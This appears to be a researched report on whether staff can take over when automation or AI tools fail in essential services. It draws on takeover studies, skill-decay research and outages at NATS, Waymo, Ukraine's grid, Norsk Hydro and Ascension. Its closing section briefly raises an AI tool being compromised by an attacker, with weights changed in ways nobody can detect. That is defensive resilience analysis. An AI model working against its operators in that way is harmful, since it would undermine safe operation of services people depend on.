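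But a fast reaction isn't necessarily a good takeover. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers reacted sooner but checked their surroundings less carefully and braked more. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steer steadily again. The ten-second demand therefore gives drivers about seven seconds more than they need, on average, to first touch the wheel, but at least 25 seconds less than they need to steer steadily. This shortfall doesn't mean that most drivers would crash, because unsteady steering often does no harm.

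Drivers can be looking at a hazard and still be slow to understand that they need to act. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people drive on a test track with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. At the end of the drive, the car approached a stationary object that it would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the object, although they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Several had expected the car to avoid it.

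A control room can make the same mistake if it times its drills only until an operator presses "manual". An operator can do that within two seconds and still not know which pumps are running. The more useful measure is the time until the operators have confirmed that the service is at or above its minimum level.

The exact driving times don't apply to operators, because drivers mostly respond to something visible on the road ahead, while an operator may have to work out the state of a whole network. The regulation also requires the car to manage without the driver if the driver never responds. In a waterworks, a simple backup controller would take over when no operator responds.

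### When work arrives faster than people can do it

Even a perfect takeover fails if the people can't keep up afterwards. Suppose an AI tool sorts and processes cases for an essential service, such as requests for urgent medical advice. If people work more slowly than the cases arrive, the queue grows:

Backlog = (arrival rate − manual rate) × length of outage

After the repair, the service can clear the queue only with whatever capacity new cases don't use up:

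Clearing time = backlog ÷ (restored rate − arrival rate)

In a hypothetical example, 300 cases arrive every hour, and staff can handle 60 an hour without the AI tool. After a four-hour outage, (300 − 60) × 4 = 960 cases are waiting. If the restored service handles 400 cases an hour, it can keep up with new arrivals and clear 100 waiting cases an hour, so it takes 960 ÷ 100 = 9.6 hours to catch up. The four-hour outage therefore disrupts the service for 13.6 hours in total.

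The provider can change several of these numbers, with quite different effects:

| Change | Cases waiting when the tool returns | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 9.6 |
| Twice as much manual capacity, 120 an hour | 720 | 7.2 |
| Outage lasts two hours | 480 | 4.8 |
| Arrivals held to 200 an hour until the queue clears | 560 | 2.8 |
| Restored service handles only 320 an hour | 960 | 48 |

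Doubling the staff helps less than one might expect, because 120 an hour is still far below 300. Reducing demand helps both during the outage and while the queue clears. In the last row, a provider that bought an efficient tool with almost no spare capacity takes two days to recover from a morning's outage.

#### Can people keep up with the urgent cases?

If one case in five is urgent, 60 urgent cases arrive each hour, which is exactly as many as staff can handle. On average they keep up with these, and none of the 960 waiting cases is urgent. The best argument for a small manual team is that it can protect people from harm without doing all of the tool's work.

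A team with no slack falls behind whenever several cases arrive close together. In a standard model from queueing theory, with random arrivals and random handling times, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is 1 ÷ (handling rate − arrival rate). If a team can handle 60 urgent cases an hour and 48 arrive, the average is 1/12 of an hour, or five minutes. If 57 arrive, it is 20 minutes, and if 60 arrive, the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing. Real teams don't fit the model exactly, but any team that runs close to its limit will have this problem.

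Someone also has to find the urgent cases. Suppose five people each handle 12 cases an hour, which gives the team its capacity of 60. If judging a case's urgency takes half a minute, sorting 300 cases takes 150 minutes of work every hour. That occupies two and a half of the five people, and the rest can handle only 30 urgent cases, half of what the team seemed able to do. If the AI tool was doing the sorting, a provider has to count that work too. A simple rule, such as asking callers one question before they join the queue, can help, although it will misclassify some of them. Some cases that could wait will also become urgent if they wait long enough.

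The NRC bases minimum staffing on the hardest credible conditions. The smallest permitted crew has to complete the most demanding tasks accurately and on time while dealing with everything else. The NRC also looks at workload, because the performance of a crew that only just copes is "fragile" and leaves little room for a further complication. This is the same problem as saturation in Woods's theory. If the plan depends on extra people, the time it takes to call them in counts towards the time required.

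The 2007 guidance adds that nobody should have two emergency jobs at once. Someone who is fighting a fire can't also open the valves. Similarly, if the only engineer who can repair an AI tool is also one of the five people on the manual team, the provider must either run the service with four people or leave the tool unrepaired.

### A flight plan that stopped the software

The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023 involved ordinary software rather than an AI tool, but it can be used to check both the time margin and the backlog arithmetic. NATS, the company that manages most UK airspace, used an automatic system to turn airlines' flight plans into data for its controllers. One plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, contained two waypoints that were far apart but had the same three-letter name. The software couldn't process the route and shut down. The backup ran the same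 software, received the same plan and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds.

Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, and NATS had about four hours of flight data stored, so the time available was about four hours. The repair took about six hours, so the margin was about minus two hours.

Most of that time went on diagnosis. The independent review commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority found that an engineer working remotely could not fix the fault, and that an engineer then took about an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which didn't fix it either. More than four hours passed before anyone asked the software's manufacturer for help. Once the manufacturer was involved, the cause became clear fairly quickly. An earlier telephone call to the manufacturer might therefore have kept the repair within the stored four hours.

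Staff meanwhile entered flight plans by hand, at a rate usually quoted as about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred for the automatic system. If 300 plans an hour needed processing, staff could enter a fifth of them. Doubling the number of people entering plans would still have left most flights without a plan in the system.

The flights didn't form a simple queue, because aircraft can't wait in the air for hours. NATS cut the arrival rate to what it could manage safely, and airlines delayed or cancelled flights. Restricting traffic was the right choice for safety, but more than 700,000 passengers were affected, according to the review. The clearing formula also underestimates the disruption here, because it covers only the time the failed system needs to catch up, and the people who depend on that system may need much longer. NATS lifted its restrictions the same evening, but aircraft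 and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers waited days for a seat.

### Every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis, which use AI, stopped at junctions and in traffic, and the company suspended its service. A taxi service isn't essential in the sense used here, but stalled cars can block streets that ambulances need.

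In its account a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, which led to a backlog and delayed some responses. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the waits, so it doesn't show whether the team was slightly or many times too small.

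An example with invented figures suggests that it could easily have been the latter. Suppose 800 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour, which about seven people can answer if the requests are evenly spread. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, there are 4,800 requests an hour, and the company needs 80 people. With only ten on duty, the queue grows by 4,200 an hour according to the backlog formula. In reality, a stopped car asks only once, so the queue can't exceed 800, the point at which the entire fleet is stopped in the road.

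A staffing ratio based on normal days works only if the tools need help at different times. A power cut, a storm or a faulty software update makes them all need help at once, when extra staff are also hardest to find. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests for help in the next power cut, but it won't help with other events that the cars aren't prepared for.

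## Can people who rely on automation still do the work without it?

People who rely on automation can usually still do the work without it, but often more slowly and with more mistakes. A provider's fallback plan is therefore less reliable if it uses times measured when staff did the job by hand every day. Researchers have studied the problem for decades in cockpits and process plants. The evidence on AI tools is much newer, and the two main studies of experienced staff have conflicting results.

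### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators therefore get the rare, hard cases and lose the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases.

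When experienced operators change a setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the process swings around the target. After a long period of only watching the process, a formerly experienced operator may control it like an inexperienced one. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's corrections. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that point.

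There are three problems here, and they need different remedies:

1. Lost attention. Operators have the skill but don't know what state the process is in.
2. Skill decay. Operators could once do the job well and have become worse at it through lack of practice.
3. Skill never acquired. Newer staff learned the job with the automation running. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

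All three can make an operator slow to take over in a drill. But more manual practice does little to help an operator who was slow only because they weren't following what the tool was doing.

### Losing track of the situation

People can lose attention within a single shift. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. A common remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from automation in a hurry has to act without that preparation.

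Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated driving navigation task. An expert system gave participants one of five levels of help, from none to full automation, and then failed. Participants who had used full automation took longer to make decisions on their own and understood the situation less well, although they had picked up the basic facts about as well as the others. Those who had kept some part in the decisions were less affected. One laboratory session is too short for people to lose a skill, so the delay must have come from attention.

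Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that as automation did more of the work, routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In a control room, a tool that recommends switching steps would therefore be riskier than one that ranks alarms.

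The pattern may be weaker among professionals. In an experiment reported in 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Experienced operators may be better at following what the automation is doing because they know what they would have done themselves. If so, the next generation of operators might not have this advantage.

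### What pilots forget

Skills fade over months and years. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles and found almost no loss within a day of training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss that large would move the average person down to about the 8th percentile of the original group. People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. Most of these studies did not look at people with decades of experience, who probably forget more slowly.

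Stephen Casner and colleagues published the most useful experiment on experienced staff in 2014. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

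Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these cognitive tasks. Perhaps following the automation closely gives pilots practice, but the study can't establish this, because less capable pilots might also get bored more easily.

Manual skills do decline somewhat. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with Casner's result, since a pilot can become less precise and still fly well enough.

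Most control room operators need to work out what is happening and what to do next, which Casner's pilots found hard, but they don't need fine motor skills. A drill that checks whether operators remember which buttons to press would therefore test the skill they are most likely to keep.

### Colonoscopy after the AI

The most direct evidence on professionals who have used AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

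Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The odds of finding one were still 31 per cent lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

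Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience to lose a skill. It seems more likely that they had got used to the markers and looked less carefully on days without them, which would be a loss of attention. They may also have been busier, since by the study's counts they did 795 eligible examinations before the tool arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also points to seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate before and after, but found too few to support a firm conclusion.

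A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers had removed it. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
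|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors performed no better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The tool had helped them while they had it, but it had not taught them anything that lasted or harmed their own ability. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as evidence of lasting learning.

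The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one. Among the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection ran from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. A 24 per cent fall in the odds would take their detection rate from about 28 to 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were gaining ordinary experience over roughly two years, which could hide some deskilling. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

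The studies also differed in how doctors lost access to the AI. The Norwegian doctors lost the tool altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. If switching is what harms attention, the Polish study is closer to an outage, in which staff expect the tool to return soon.

### Skills that beginners never learn

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with a standard chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the chat version than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chat version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those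 who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

Working adults can have the same problem when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are the closest to the work of supervising an AI tool. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

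Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

AI may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of these three problems and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI had helped some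 weaker participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

Doing fractions for fifteen minutes is very different from running a power grid, and participants lost nothing by skipping problems. Still, the experiment suggests that people who are used to instant answers may give up too early when an AI tool fails and they have to take over.

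Over longer periods, the evidence is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users who had qualified for the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that qualification selects people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. This gives essential services a reason to test trainees without AI, because good work done with it doesn't show which way they have been using it.

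### Trials with beginners, observations of experts

Random assignment is the best way to show that automation caused a difference, because the groups are otherwise alike on average. Researchers have mostly used it with learners and for short periods.

| Study | Participants | Time with the automation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 airline pilots | Years | Everyone |
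| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | About three months | Everyone |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 6 of them experienced | Months | Everyone |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Random classes |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers new to a library | Up to 35 minutes | A random half |
| Liu and colleagues | 585 online participants | About 10 minutes | A random group |

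The Polish centres randomised which days had AI. That can show whether AI helps on the day, but it can't isolate the effect on doctors' own skills, because every doctor used it. A more convincing trial would give a tool to randomly chosen hospitals or control rooms for a year, then test staff without it, both at those sites and at the sites that weren't given it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same gap more generally. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn but not across whole workplaces, and workplace data record how people use AI without showing what they learn from it. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

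### Automation that obstructs a takeover

An attentive and skilled operator can still fail if the automation interferes. In a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, Michael Rayo and colleagues traced how mismatches developed between what the crew expected, what the machines did and what was happening. According to Woods's summary, automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix a problem. Crews couldn't always tell which system had authority over what, and some mode changes were hidden from them. Difficulty reconfiguring the automation led to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

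Sometimes one automated system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Two years later, an engine lost power on a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which hid how serious the imbalance had become. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A display showing how close the autopilot was to its limit might have prevented the dive, as might better flying.

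An optimiser at a waterworks could similarly mask a burst main by pumping harder. The pressure would look normal until the reservoir was nearly empty, and the operators would then take over with little water left. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual results, and that they fail obviously.

Rayo and colleagues chose events in which something had gone wrong, so their findings don't show how often automation makes a takeover easier. They found that crews were central to resolving the automation's misbehaviour. The main lesson for providers is that a poor takeover doesn't prove the operators need more training, because they may have handled a badly designed handover about as well as anyone could.

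### Keeping the skills in use

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The pilots' results support this indirectly. Those with more recent practice flew more precisely, but nobody had assigned them to fly more or less often, so the practice may not have caused the difference.

When a tool does the work better than a person, practising without it on the real service makes the service worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital did one colonoscopy in ten without AI to keep its doctors in practice, it would miss adenomas in roughly eight more patients per thousand. The hospital might avoid many of these misses by running the tool silently and, before the examination ended, showing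 the doctor what it had marked. This would also give the doctor feedback, which Bainbridge considers essential for building this kind of knowledge.

During practice, the tool has to be actually unavailable. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a clearer warning, about a quarter still did. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. She thought operators valued knowing they could take over, and that a job of pure monitoring was boring and carried a lot of responsibility.

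Rotating a task between person and machine can help people stay attentive. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks by hand. They were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they noticed significantly more of its failures. This is good causal evidence, but only about noticing failures in a laboratory, and dealing with a failure takes further skill. Frequent rotation could also confuse people about who is doing what, a problem Rayo and colleagues found in cockpits.

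Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous or too rare in the real service. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. People can do well in exercises and still handle a real emergency badly. Casner and colleagues reported in 2013 that 18 airline pilots responded well to stalls and other abnormal events when these came up in the familiar training format, but less reliably when the same events came as a surprise.

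Varied training seems to help. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared two small groups of airline pilots who practised controlling a damaged aircraft. The group that trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a surprise test than the group that trained with predictable ones. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses for extreme situations. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

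The tutoring version in Bastani's trial suggests that a tool for new staff can be designed to do less harm. A provider could also teach them to do the job by hand before giving them the tool. That seems sensible, but none of these trials tested it.

### When a lost skill doesn't matter

Some skills, such as using a slide rule, are not worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering the syntax of functions to matter less as AI coding tools spread. Staff who spend time preserving an obsolete skill also have less time to learn to supervise the tool.

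*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. Workers rise through skill levels at a rate that depends on their effort, and slip back at a fixed rate. Each worker chooses the effort *e* that maximises *p*(*e* + *h*) − *γe*, where *h* is the AI's help, *p* is the reward from effort and help combined, and *γ* is the burden of each unit of effort. If each extra unit of effort or help adds less reward than the one before, there is a best total for *e* + *h*, so workers who get more help put in less effort and gain skill more slowly. The AI can raise output at every skill level and still lower average output, because more workers end up at the lower levels.

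As an invented example, suppose a skilled worker produces 10 units alone and 11 with the tool, and an unskilled worker produces 4 alone and 6 with it. Before the tool arrives, 80 per cent of workers are skilled, so average output is 8.8 units.

| Share of workers who are skilled | Average output with the tool | Average output when the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 60% | 9.0 | 7.6 |
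| 40% | 8.0 | 6.4 |

If the share falls to 60 per cent, output during an outage falls from 8.8 to 7.6. The provider still produces more on an ordinary day than it did before the tool, so an economist looking at ordinary output might reasonably conclude that the lost skills were not worth keeping. The lower outage output is acceptable if the minimum service level is 7, but if the minimum is 8, the provider can no longer meet it during an outage, even though its normal results have improved.

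So the objection holds for a skill if the fallback doesn't depend on staff having kept it and they don't need it to check the tool while it is working. The fallback may not depend on it because a simple controller can do the task, the service can go without the task until the tool is back, or staff can relearn the skill in the time available. Operators may never again have to calculate a chlorine dose on paper if a basic controller can hold a safe one, but they still need to recognise a wrong dose.

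Organizations can easily misjudge which skills they will need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It started again in 2015, partly because an attacker could disrupt the satellites. The academy could reverse its decision because people still knew how to teach the subject. A service provider may find it much harder to revive manual skills after its last manual operators have retired.

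## What has happened when essential services lost their automation or AI?

When essential services have lost their automation, people have usually kept part of the service going, but more slowly and at considerable cost. Much of what helped them, such as old switches and retired colleagues, was available by luck. Most of the evidence concerns conventional software, because there is still no well-documented case of an essential service losing an AI tool it depended on. The same questions apply to each case: what the organisation lost, who took over, how much of the service continued and for how long, what it cost, and what anyone had prepared.

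### Ukraine's grid, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers at their substations. Attackers had broken into three regional distribution companies, probably through infected email attachments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the attack affected more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, gives a minimum of 27 substations. It suggests the real number was higher, which it must have been, since one company alone had reported 30.

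The companies lost remote control of the substations. The attackers corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control room, so operators could not have closed the breakers from their desks even with working computers. They also erased workstations, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with fake calls.

Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, everyone had electricity again within three to six hours. Most of Ukraine never lost power, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low.

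But manual operation lasted much longer than the blackout. The companies were still operating substations manually more than two months later. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that automation was lost for almost a year. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations day and night would take 8,400 working hours a week, or more than 200 full-time jobs. The companies probably didn't staff every site continuously, but a company that can staff its substations for six hours may still be unable to do so for a year.

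The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, as E&E News reported, and the crews knew how to use them from dealing with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Nobody had planned for an intruder operating the controls, so Lee and Conway object to calling the quick restoration a defensive success. The crews' methods also might not work elsewhere. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread across several states.

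The attackers in Ukraine caused the blackout by using the control system to open the breakers, and they disabled the system afterwards. SANS points out that losing the control system doesn't normally cut the power on a distribution network, because the breakers stay as they are until something moves them.

### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Few large organisations have described a return to manual work as openly as Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, though making aluminium is not an essential service. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, spread through the network that all Hydro's businesses shared. Hydro's IT staff then shut down the network and servers to contain it.

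The machines in most factories were not directly connected to this network and could keep running. But the factories had lost their customer lists and order books, so they could not go on for long, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer details. A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, was largely unaffected because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, had printed out all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder.

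Some machines had been automatic for so long that nobody on the current staff had run them by hand, and retired employees came back to help. Bainbridge had warned of this problem in 1983. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, thinks newspapers exaggerated in crediting pensioners with saving the company, but he accepts that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that some manual controls are worth putting back.

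How much production continued varied widely across Hydro's businesses. Hydro reported on the first day that its energy, bauxite and alumina businesses were running normally, as were its smelters, though with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, was hit worst. It was running at half capacity two days after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). By early April, Hydro put three of the business's four units at around 90 per cent and the fourth at 75 per cent. Most of the group had to work without its usual computers for six to eight weeks.

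Hydro (2019) estimated its loss in the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner. Hydro later put the total at around 800 million. If both estimates are right, about two-fifths of the loss came in that first full week, so a fallback that starts quickly can save much more than one that takes a week to organise.

Hydro had practised for a cyberattack, although not one on this scale, and had backups that were separate from its main network. Its hydropower stations, the part of the company closest to an essential service, escaped because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the company's general IT. Most of this account comes from Hydro's managers. Microsoft, which Hydro had called in to help, published another detailed account on its website, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Both companies had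 reasons to present the recovery favourably, but Hydro also reported the production figures to investors, who could hold it accountable for their accuracy.

Soviet switches, a sceptic's ring binder and retired machinists are poor things to rely on, because a provider could lose all three in an ordinary modernisation without anyone deciding to give up the fallback.

### Ascension, May 2024

Ascension is a Catholic non-profit that runs about 140 hospitals in the United States. On 8 May 2024 it detected a ransomware attack, which had started when an employee downloaded a malicious file by mistake. Its hospitals lost access to their electronic health records, some of their phones, and the systems for ordering tests, procedures and medicines.

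Doctors and nurses switched to paper records. The hospitals stayed open, but several sent ambulances elsewhere, and Ascension postponed some non-urgent operations and appointments. It restored the electronic records region by region and finished on 14 June, a little over five weeks after the attack. Staff then had to copy information from the paper notes into the electronic records. For the financial year that ended that month, Ascension reported a net loss of about $1.1 billion, which it blamed partly on the attack.

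Like most hospitals, Ascension had procedures for working through computer downtime. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had advised hospitals to prepare for four weeks or longer without critical technology. But clinicians who spoke to the reporters Rachana Pradhan and Kate Wells described a disorderly response, with late or missing laboratory results and mistakes with medicines. One nurse in Wichita said that confusing paperwork had nearly led him to give a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic. Ascension said its staff were trained to provide safe care during such disruptions.

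These accounts come from people who chose to speak, so we can't tell from them how common the mistakes were. But they show why going back to paper can be worse than never having left it. An electronic records system also checks the work, for example when a nurse scans a barcode to confirm that a medicine is meant for the patient. Hospitals that used paper every day had other checks, suitable forms, and staff who filled them in constantly. When Ascension's staff went back to paper, they lost the electronic checks and no longer had all of the older ones.

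### What happens to patients

Researchers have measured the effects of several other hospital attacks. In 2023, Christian Dameff and colleagues published a study of how a 2021 ransomware attack on Scripps Health in San Diego affected two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation and had working computers.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks from the attack |
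|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The attack may not explain all of these increases. The departments had 6,114 visits in the four weeks before the attack, 7,039 in the four weeks starting with it, and 6,704 in the four weeks after that, so visits may have been rising anyway in spring 2021. The jump in ambulance arrivals and strokes is harder to explain without the attack, because Scripps was diverting emergency patients. Diverting patients is part of a hospital's fallback, and it uses up the spare capacity of nearby hospitals.

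A 2024 study looked at cardiac arrests at the same neighbouring hospitals. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they arrived, the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 per cent before the attack to 4.5 per cent during it, then returned to 41 per cent afterwards. There were only a few dozen patients, so the true effect could be far smaller, but a drop and recovery this large is worrying.

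Evidence on deaths at the attacked hospitals is mixed. In a 2023 working paper, Hannah Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with others, using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Patient numbers fell by about a fifth in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died instead of the usual three. By contrast, Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no difference in mortality at the English hospitals that the WannaCry ransomware infected in 2017, although admissions fell by about 6 per cent. WannaCry's main disruption lasted about a week, and total mortality would not reflect most delays and near misses.

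A hospital hit by a cyberattack loses its records, laboratory links and sometimes its phones at once. Losing only an AI tool that flags urgent scans should do much less harm, as long as staff can still open the scans. The hospital figures therefore show how bad things can get when staff have to take over with a weak fallback, but they shouldn't be used to predict the effects of an ordinary AI outage.

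### Five ways an AI tool can fail a service

All three organisations knew within hours that something was badly wrong. With an AI tool, that depends on how it fails:

| What happens to the tool | How operators find out | What makes the takeover harder |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | It stops responding | The same fault may have disabled the phones, the records or the backup |
| Plausible but wrong output | Often only from the harm | They have to work out which earlier outputs were wrong |
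| Compromise by an attacker | From odd behaviour, or not at all | The tool may work against them |
| Withdrawal by the supplier or a government | From an announcement | The tool may never come back |
| Deliberate shutdown for safety | Someone decides on it | Stopping does harm of its own |

The attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid used the software that opened the breakers as it was designed to be used, so they didn't need to break it. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, therefore recommends contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. An AI tool with authority to open breakers would give an intruder the same power. An attack can also become much faster than the response, because crews still have to drive to the substations. By Lee and Conway's account, the work that took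 about 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took the attackers' new software 45 seconds a year later.

A compromised tool is also slow to return to service. Michael Assante of SANS asked in E&E News how a company could know that nothing else was hidden in its equipment. That question is probably even harder to answer for a large AI model, because nobody can read through its billions of numerical weights and find the ones an attacker changed.

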